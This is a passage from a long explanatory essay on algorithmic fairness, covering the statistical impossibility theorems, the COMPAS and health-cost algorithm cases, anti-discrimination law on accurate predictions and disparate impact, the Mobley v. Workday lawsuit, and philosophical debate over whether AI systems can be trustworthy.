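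An exception occurs when every high scorer is qualified, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups and the false negative rates can be equal too. However, low scores would no longer be equally informative. If both groups had a false negative rate of 20 percent, about 17 percent of A's low scorers would be qualified, compared with 9 percent of B's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general theorem about scores that express probabilities. They consider three conditions:

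- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a given score, the share who are positive equals that score.
- Balance for the positive class: positive people, such as the qualified applicants, get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negative people get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. This is true whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a system can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

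If scores are calibrated, their sum in each group equals the number of qualified people. In A, 50 scores of 0.8 and 50 of 0.2 add up to 50, and in B, 20 scores of 0.8 and 80 of 0.2 add up to 32. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, y the average score of its qualified members, and x the average score of its unqualified members. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). Two groups with different values of p therefore can't have the same x and y unless prediction is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. In the example, y is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, while x is 0.32 in A and 0.24 in B.

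Neither result gives the size of the inequality that remains. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives it with an equation for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. A weighted sum of the miscalibration within groups and the two kinds of imbalance equals what the paper calls the total unfairness budget. For yes-or-no outcomes, this budget is the average squared error of the scores multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative ones.

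In the hiring example, the average squared error is 0.16. Group A makes up 61 percent of the qualified applicants and 42 percent of the unqualified, so the budget is about 0.03. Since the scores are calibrated within both groups, all of it is imbalance. Adjusting the scores without changing their accuracy could only exchange this imbalance for miscalibration, but more accurate scores would shrink the budget. If high and low scores were right 90 percent of the time instead of 80, with the same base rates, the employer would reject 10 percent of the qualified people in A and about 23 percent in B. The gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 13.

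This is good evidence for the view that much unfairness is a lack of reliability. In experiments on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin also found that many existing methods for making models fairer mostly replaced one kind of unfairness with another, and tended to increase the total when they made predictions worse. However, the budget is a net figure. Imbalances against the two groups can cancel out, so the total can be small even when both imbalances are large.

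The link with accuracy is also weaker when the outcome is a matter of degree. Suppose job performance is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and software detects only whether a person is in the top half, which it scores 0.75, or the bottom half, which it scores 0.25. One group makes up 90 percent of the top half and 10 percent of the bottom half, but within each half performance is unrelated to group. These scores are calibrated for both groups, and people who perform equally well always get the same score, even though the groups' average performance differs and the predictions are rough. Elzayn and Goldin use a case like this to show that the impossibility does not automatically extend beyond yes-or-no predictions.

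### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers worked out these theorems during an argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gives scores from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire with no question about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years, and published its method and figures in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive here is someone labelled higher-risk who did not reoffend, so false positives hurt the people scored, whereas in hiring false negatives do.

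The false positive rate was 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The false negative rate was 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. By ProPublica's count, 63 percent of the Black defendants with higher-risk labels reoffended, compared with 59 percent of the white defendants with those labels. Flores and colleagues found that the scores were also well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

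The two sides' figures are compatible because the base rates in the data differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova's equation holds for any set of counts, including ProPublica's. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and the same FNR for both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9.

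This does not show that the difference was acceptable. Chouldechova points out that if a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended are punished more harshly on average in the group with the higher false positive rate. If the label added a year to a sentence, for example, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not. Differences in criminal history did not explain all of the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

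*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it changes the predictive values, which Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica reported.

Like other arrest data, the records reflect policing as well as crime. According to figures Chouldechova cites, US police had recently solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some people in the data probably reoffended without getting caught. If this happened more often in one group than in the other, the base rates, error rates and calibration could all be misleading.

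### Predicting cost and missing need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer and colleagues, provides clearer evidence of what can happen when a system predicts the wrong thing. It examines commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The data covered 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black.

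The software accurately predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and a later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), notes that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. So at any given score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of places in the extra-care program from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

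As with the CV scores, reliability here depends on the task. A hospital finance office could have trusted the scores to forecast spending, but a doctor should not have trusted them to identify the sickest patients. Using cost as the target meant giving places to patients who would be expensive ahead of equally ill patients who would receive less care. That is a judgement about who should get help, even if the developers thought of cost only as a convenient stand-in for health. Testing the scores against cost records would not have revealed this judgement.

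The choice of outcome also affects the fairness measures. The scores would pass a test of calibration within groups if the outcome were cost, but they fail it when the outcome is illness. Anyone who uses calibration to test fairness must therefore first decide which outcome matters. The 2025 study tested a method that compares possible outcomes, including total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and identifies the one that produces the least bias between groups. The method needed data on only 1,024 patients. But somebody still has to choose which outcomes to compare, and decide that the number of illnesses measures need better than cost does.

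Unlike the COMPAS dispute, this case did not require a choice between two reasonable standards. The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. Retraining reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

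### Is calibration the only requirement?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven criteria, including all those above, and argues that none is necessary for fairness except, perhaps, calibration within groups. He therefore rejects the conclusion that almost every prediction about groups with different base rates is unfair, which would follow from the theorems if fairness required all the measures above to be equal.

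Hedden needs only one perfectly fair algorithm that violates a criterion to show that fairness doesn't require it. He imagines that everyone receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's label as the score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to do as well.

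In room A, 12 people have coins labelled with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, each room gets 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. But an algorithm that predicts heads for every label above 0.5 has a false negative rate of 10 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, false positive rates of 30 and 40 percent, and positive predictive values of 75 and 60 percent. It violates every criterion except calibration. This happens because the coins in room B are closer to 50-50 and so harder to predict, not because the algorithm treats anyone worse for being in that room.

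Equal base rates are one of the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, so some algorithm could meet all three of their conditions here. One such algorithm would give everybody a score of 0.5, but it would ignore the labels, and it is hard to see how that would be fairer to anyone.

Hedden defends calibration by arguing that without it, the same score would be different evidence for different groups. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance for people in A and a 60 percent chance for people in B, using it the same way for both would be a mistake. He does not think calibration is enough for fairness, and the hiring example supports him. Suppose the employer stopped reading CVs from group B and gave all 100 applicants a score of 0.32. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 32 of the 100 are qualified, but the employer would reject all 100, including the qualified applicants.

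The lazy employer is also a problem for a rival proposal by the philosopher Benjamin Eva. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that Eva wants differences in groups' average scores to match differences in their base rates. The lazy employer meets this standard too. Hedden can reply that ignoring B's CVs breaches some other requirement of fairness, about how the employer arrives at the scores. That seems right, but then statistics about the results are not enough to tell whether a system is fair.

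Critics of Hedden's argument say that real social groups are not like rooms. *People are not coins* (2022) argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without making predictions for others unreasonably worse. David Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict success, so they have trouble showing that they are exceptions. The 16 qualified people in group B with low scores may be in this position.

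Hedden acknowledges that nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, but he replies that a single example, however artificial, is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unequal error rates are unfair in every possible case. It does not answer Lazar and Stone, who could accept the coin example and still object to unequal error rates when past injustice caused them and somebody could reduce them without an unreasonable burden.

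Other critics doubt that calibration deserves its special status. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Hu denies that calibration within groups makes scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and only a perfectly accurate system could be calibrated for all of them. Suppose that half of the 50 high scorers in group A studied part-time, and that 15 of those 25 are qualified, while all of the other 25 are. A high score then indicates a 60 percent chance of being qualified for the part-time students and a 100 percent chance for the other high scorers in the group, even though the scores are calibrated for group A as a whole. A defender could require calibration only for groups that matter socially, such as those defined by race or sex, but fairness would then depend on social facts, which the coin example leaves out.

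*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) takes the middle position that a failure of calibration is unfair in some situations and not in others. If so, examples involving coins or court cases can't settle the question for all systems.

Calibration can also conflict with blindness, the idea that a fair system should not use information about which group people belong to. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a medical risk score that underestimated Black participants' risk when it did not use race, probably in part because their family history records were less complete. A version that used race was better calibrated. It also raised the share of Black participants in the half of people with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent. Hedden says that if fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness, he would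 be inclined to give up blindness.

A different approach is to look for signs that a decision-maker cares less about one group. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference between groups as initial evidence of unfairness. In the hiring example, the software makes 10 errors of each kind in group A, but 4 false positives and 16 false negatives in group B, so the employer looks much stricter with group B. Hellman also thinks the ratio is worth checking, but warns that it can only suggest unfairness because it depends partly on base rates. In the example, the ratios differ even though the employer uses the same cut-off for both groups.

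### What a norm can demand when its versions conflict

People can hold on to a normative expectation however often it is breached, but they have more reason to give it up if it is proven impossible to meet. If no available system could give group B the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate as group A, nobody can owe group B all three, and an applicant who demanded them would have to give up at least one.

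The impossibility theorems don't require anyone to give up the demand for fair treatment, because they are about statistical measures and fairness may not consist in any of them. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that calling a conflict between these measures an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". People who have to approve or reject a system still need some way to choose between the measures.

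One approach, as with the forecast of Amy's risk, is to look at what the decision does to people. If a court uses COMPAS to decide whom to detain, a false positive can take away someone's freedom, so a group with a higher false positive rate has a serious complaint. If a charity used the same scores to offer housing or job training, a false positive would give someone help that another person might need more, and the group with more false positives would have much less to complain about.

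Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that makes the choice more explicit. Under it, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify different outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm, depending on a morally arbitrary trait such as race. If being qualified justifies getting a job, the employer's rule is unfair, because qualified applicants have an 80 percent chance in A and a 50 percent chance in B. If the relevant feature is instead the evidence the employer has when it decides, the rule passes, because people with the same score have the same prospects. The two sides therefore need to argue about which features count, a question the principle leaves open. Lay opinion may not settle that question. In a survey of 85 people reported in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), opinions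 about unequal accuracy varied with its apparent cause.

The employer's view has some merit. An employer can't act on facts it doesn't have, and a rule that used the same evidence differently for each group would need its own justification. But the employer has some control over the evidence. The theorems apply to a system with a given level of accuracy, so they don't show that 50 percent is the lowest false negative rate group B could have.

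Suppose the employer gave a further test to all 130 low scorers in both groups, and the test identified half of the qualified people without passing anyone unqualified. The false negative rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent in A and from 50 to 25 percent in B. The rates would necessarily remain unequal because the test misses half of the qualified people, but eight more qualified people from B would get jobs and nobody would lose a job because of their group. The impossibility of equal rates therefore doesn't justify refusing to give the test. The employer might still object that 130 tests cost too much or that it has no more jobs to offer, but an applicant can dispute those reasons.

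## When the law forbids an accurate prediction

In anti-discrimination law, whether accuracy is a defense depends on how the prediction is made. An employer or insurer who uses sex itself as a predictor usually breaks the law, even if the prediction is right. But one who uses a neutral test that excludes more women than men can often defend it by showing that it predicts well.

### Pensions for women who live longer

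In the early 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid the same monthly pension to retired women and men of the same age, seniority and salary. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made female employees contribute 14.84 percent more than men. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the higher contributions violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

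The Court accepted the forecast, but Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, relied on the wording of Title VII, which protects any "individual" from discrimination because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and the department was charging them throughout their careers for long retirements they would never have. Although nobody could identify these women in advance, Stevens held that a true generalisation about a group does not justify penalising a member it does not fit.

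Insurers judge fairness by a different standard. They call a price actuarially fair if it equals the expected cost of covering a person, given what the insurer knows. Suppose women live an average of 21 years after retiring and men 18, and a pension pays $10,000 a year. Ignoring interest, a woman's pension costs $210,000 on average and a man's $180,000. If equal numbers of each join and everyone pays $195,000, each man pays $15,000 more than his expected cost and each woman $15,000 less. On this view, charging everyone the same price treats people unequally. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented from this part of the ruling, thought the department was charging women for their longevity rather than their sex.

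Stevens replied that insurance always moves money from better risks to poorer ones. Few people object when the fit and the unfit pay the same, and he thought only habit made a subsidy between the sexes seem less fair. A consistent actuary could answer that insurers should charge different prices according to fitness too. But Stevens also pointed out that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy by race, and that a law against racial discrimination could hardly let employers dock Black or white workers' pay to reflect them. This point is harder for the actuary to answer, because the racial forecast might be just as accurate, so anyone who would allow the price difference for sex but not for race needs a reason other than accuracy.

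Equal prices can also drive people away. If half the men in the example refused to pay $195,000, the average cost of the remaining pensions would rise to $200,000, and more men might then leave. Companies that sell insurance to the public face this problem, but the department did not because its employees had to contribute.

### Test-Achats and the price of insurance

European law once explicitly accepted accuracy as a defence for pricing insurance by sex. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge women and men the same, but Article 5(2) let member states exempt insurers where "relevant and accurate" data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance, and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) declared the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012.

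The Court did not fault the insurers' statistics. According to the European Commission's (2011) guidelines, the problem was that the exemption had no time limit, so member states could have kept unequal prices forever under a directive meant to end them. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had gone further. In an opinion quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, she argued that insurers may not use sex as "a kind of substitute criterion" for habits that affect how long people live, such as drinking, smoking and exercise. An insurer can ask about smoking directly, for example. Her argument is weaker where the better information is expensive, or where biology explains part of the difference between the sexes.

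According to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011), the European insurers' federation said that price differences between the sexes had a solid actuarial basis and warned that some groups would pay more. The federation was right that the change had costs, which fell on both sexes. In *European Court rules “No Go” to differential gender pricing and benefits*, the law firm CMS expected women to lose the lower car insurance premiums they received for their better accident record, and men to receive smaller annuities.

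Under the Commission's guidelines, insurers can still use data on sex to work out how much money to hold in reserve, as long as it does not change what an individual pays. They can also charge more for a powerful car, even though more men drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. By that standard, an employer could consider a gap in someone's employment history if it predicted skill among women and among men, but not if it predicted skill only because it indicated who was a woman.

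### Griggs and the neutral test

The Duke Power Company used to confine Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it began to require both a high school diploma and intelligence tests for new employees in the other departments. In 1960, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before these requirements were doing the same jobs satisfactorily without a diploma.

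The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work well. The Court held that an employer could use such tests only if they were "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance" (quoted in Martin, *Griggs v. Duke Power*).

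Congress wrote this doctrine, disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes a three-step test. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

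Courts and employers often start with the four-fifths rule when they assess a gap in selection rates between groups. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

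| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Chance of so large a gap if both sexes had equal prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men, 200 women | 80 (40%) | 60 (30%) | 0.75 | Fails | Under 5% |
| 20 men, 20 women | 8 (40%) | 6 (30%) | 0.75 | Fails | Over 50% |
| 20,000 men, 20,000 women | 8,000 (40%) | 7,200 (36%) | 0.90 | Passes | Practically zero |

The rule is crude. The two smaller employers have the same ratio, but there is much evidence of a real difference at only one of them. The Guidelines therefore allow a small gap to count if it is significant statistically and in practice, and a larger one to be discounted if the numbers of people are small. The ratio can also obscure large differences in rejection rates at an early stage of hiring. If software passes 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women on to a recruiter, the ratio is 0.92, which easily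 satisfies the rule, yet women are five times as likely to be rejected.

A worker also cannot rely only on the make-up of a workforce. In *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where white workers held most of the better jobs, the Supreme Court required the workers to identify the practice that caused the imbalance. It feared that employers would adopt quotas if they had to justify every imbalance.

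The screening software in the earlier example accepted 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.4, so the employer would have to defend it. The usual defence, according to the National Women's Law Center (2026), is that the practice predicts who will perform well. Under the Guidelines, an employer can support this defence by showing that scores correlate with performance, that the test is a fair sample of the job (such as a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job requires.

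Accuracy did not help the water department, but it is therefore a defence here. The scores in the example are equally informative about both groups, and across all 200 applicants the correlation between a high score and being qualified is about 0.58, which is strong for a hiring test. The employer would probably win this part of the case even though it rejects half of B's qualified applicants and only a fifth of A's. US law is therefore closer to the employer's view of which statistics matter than to the qualified applicant's.

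However, the employer has to predict the right thing. Software that perfectly forecast the ratings of managers who underrate women would reproduce their bias. The Guidelines warn employers to check supervisors' ratings for bias, and in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) the Supreme Court rejected a study comparing test scores with supervisors' vague rankings of their staff. The defence does work against Aliyah, whose underfunded school left her without the skills employers want. An employer can lawfully reject her if its test measures those skills and the job needs them.

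One alternative is to give all 130 low scorers the further test described earlier, which would raise the number accepted from 50 to 55 in group A and from 20 to 28 in group B. The ratio would rise from 0.40 to 0.51. That still fails the four-fifths rule, but an alternative only has to reduce the impact while meeting the employer's needs. In court, the two sides would argue about the price of the tests and whether the employer had work for 13 more people. With AI systems there are usually more alternatives, because a developer can train many versions of a model that predict about equally well and compare whom each one rejects.

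Some ways to close the gap are illegal. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If group B were women, the employer could not equalise the false negative rates by accepting some low-scoring women at random. It also could not use the most accurate formula available, which forecast 73 for a woman and 77 for a man with the same test result. Under the Act, business necessity is also no defence to intentional discrimination.

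An employer can even break the law by discarding a test. New Haven threw out a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination. To discard the results lawfully, the city would have needed a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. It is therefore safest for an employer to look for a fairer test before anyone has taken the current one.

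### The European justification test

Under EU law, an employer can justify a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group only by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. The Court of Justice developed this test in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a department store that restricted part-time workers' access to its pension scheme. Most of the part-timers were women, and the store had to show that the restriction met a real business need.

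EU law has no four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women had worked long enough to claim for unfair dismissal under British law, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice doubted that this difference was large enough on its own to suggest sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap might be if it persisted for years.

Predictive validity helps show that a hiring test is appropriate, but the employer must also show that the test is necessary. Besides citing the correlation of 0.58, the employer in the example would have to explain why it could not give the low scorers the further test. In the United States, the applicants would instead have to prove that this alternative was workable. European judges can also weigh the harm to the people excluded against the benefit to the business, so a test may be unlawful even if it predicts slightly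 better than a less exclusionary one.

In both systems, accuracy is not a general excuse for using sex directly. According to the case note *ECJ Finally Paves the Way for Unisex Premiums and Benefits in Insurance*, *Test-Achats* treats sex-specific prices as direct discrimination that nobody can justify. Weerts and Binns consider whether European courts treat a proxy as direct or indirect discrimination. The classification matters because an employer usually can't defend direct discrimination by showing that the proxy predicts well.

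### The retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate impact liability. According to the order, as quoted in a Justice Department press release, such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory from their civil rights cases. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August.

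The most detailed argument for the change is a 9 June 2026 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because employers who fear liability for unequal results have a reason to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intent.

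Under the opinion, courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Workers must prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost. The further test for low scorers would probably fail as an alternative on cost alone.

*Ricci* shows that the worry about decisions by race is real, but the presumption is broad. The opinion presumes that practices such as aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, though these are very close to what the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel distinguishes *Griggs* on its facts, arguing that Duke Power's history of segregation created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the *Griggs* Court said that good intent would not save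 a test that acted as a barrier and was unrelated to the job.

People who think reliability is enough should not welcome this presumption. Under the older reading, an employer whose software rejected Black applicants far more often than others had to prove that the software worked. Under the new one, the employer could keep software that predicted nothing, as long as a link with the job was plausible and nobody could disprove it. The best argument in the opinion is that proof costs too much, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study correlating scores with performance. That is a good argument for a simpler procedure but a weaker one for presuming the study's result, especially when a vendor can run the same study for hundreds of customers.

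The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. It explains that the rescission would leave both the workers' claim and the employers' defence in the statute. Employers would, however, lose the accepted method of proving that defence. In October the rescission was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

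The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to end the annual reports in which larger employers list their staff by sex, race and type of job, which would make gaps harder to find. Employers who treat women well only because they fear the penalties now have less to fear from federal agencies. An applicant might reasonably predict worse treatment from such employers, but their duty to her under Title VII has not changed.

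Some states and cities are moving the other way. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, so they cannot escape liability by saying that the software made the choice. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual audit of automated hiring tools and publication of the ratios used in the four-fifths rule. It sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 found that the city enforced the law poorly.

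### Mobley v. Workday

The court in the leading US case on AI hiring tools has not yet considered whether the tools predict well. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening shut him out of more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed because Workday might count as an agent of the employers who used its software.

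In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and more than 15,000 have done so. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover age claims, but employers can defend against them more easily, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

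On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it only supplies software, and each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and its customers handed over does not include it.

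The missing data is a serious problem for the age claim, since nobody can calculate selection rates by age without knowing applicants' ages. Workday also argues, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. To learn whether the features changed anyone's chances, someone would have to compare older applicants' success rates with and without them.

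Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Mills reports, its members would have to sue individually. Each member would know only about their own rejections, while the evidence for disparate impact is in the other applicants' results.

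## Whether an AI system can itself be held to a norm

Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than its software because a court cannot order a program to pay damages. People still say that screening software itself should treat women and men alike. Philosophers disagree about whether this claim can be literally true or is only shorthand for a demand on the people who make and use the software.

Suppose equal numbers of qualified women and men apply to an employer whose recruiters have always interviewed 60 percent of the qualified men, 30 percent of the qualified women, and no one unqualified. The employer then buys a tool that a vendor has trained to copy those recruiters. The tool makes the same decision about every new applicant that the recruiters would have made, so qualified women are still half as likely as qualified men to get an interview. Nobody at either company wanted this result or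 checked for it. The tool has done everything its makers built it to do, but people disagree about whether it has failed to do something it ought to have done, and about who owes the women an answer.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey the debate and divide trust into reliance and an "extra factor". Philosophers have proposed responsibility, commitment and goodwill as the extra factor. They disagree mostly about whether an AI system can supply it, and whether anyone needs it to.

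### Reliance without trust

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that AI systems should be trustworthy in their own right, along with the organisations behind them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, agrees about the organisations but denies that an AI system can be trustworthy. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, takes the same view of systems that diagnose patients. With minor differences, they argue that:

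1. Trusting someone means relying on them and also expecting them to act out of goodwill, or to meet an obligation for which they can answer.
2. An AI system has no goodwill or other motives of its own, and nobody can sensibly blame it.
3. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.
4. When it does harm, somebody must still answer for the harm, and the only candidates are the people who develop, deploy and use it.

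Ryan grants that an AI system can meet several conditions of trust. Passengers in a self-driving car may be confident that it will take them where they want to go, think it competent to do so, and be vulnerable if they are wrong. But the car cannot betray them. In an example Ryan takes from Herman Tavani, a robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light even though Tavani's wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. Tavani feels let down, but admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its programming left it no alternative.

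Hatherley makes a similar point about blame. If a system's wrong diagnosis led to an avoidable death, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would be misguided to blame the system. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) gives another reason to reserve trust for people and institutions. Trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another, but only if those they trust can respond to being trusted. Institutions may be able to do this, but AI systems built for narrow tasks cannot.

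On this view, the copying tool has not wronged the women, but the employer has, and perhaps the vendor too. This seems right, and it means neither company can blame the tool. Ryan compares this to the case of a carmaker whose self-driving car crashes because of a software fault. It would be absurd for the company to deny responsibility by saying the car had made its own decision.

However, even if nobody can sensibly blame an AI system, there may still be things it ought to do. A smoke alarm, for example, ought to sound when there is smoke, whether or not anyone can blame it for failing to.

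Ryan's proposal that people should speak of "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI" also raises a difficulty. The copying tool is as reliable at its task as any system could be, so anyone who only changed the label would lose a reason for rejecting it. Ryan also wants organisations to be trustworthy, so on this view the whole demand for fairness must be directed at them.

Ryan restricts the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. The argument is harder to apply to language models, which, unlike the copying tool, can state a rule against discrimination and discuss whether a decision breaks it. That ability may show some grasp of the norm, but it doesn't show that a model can be held responsible for breaking it.

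### Obligations that come from a function

Kelp and Simion defend the kind of norm that applies to the smoke alarm. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A thing with a function ought to perform it when it is working normally in normal conditions.
2. AI systems have functions, so there are facts about what they ought to do.
3. Anything is trustworthy to the extent that it has a strong disposition to do what it ought to do.
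4. So an AI system can be trustworthy without having goodwill, a conscience or any mind at all.

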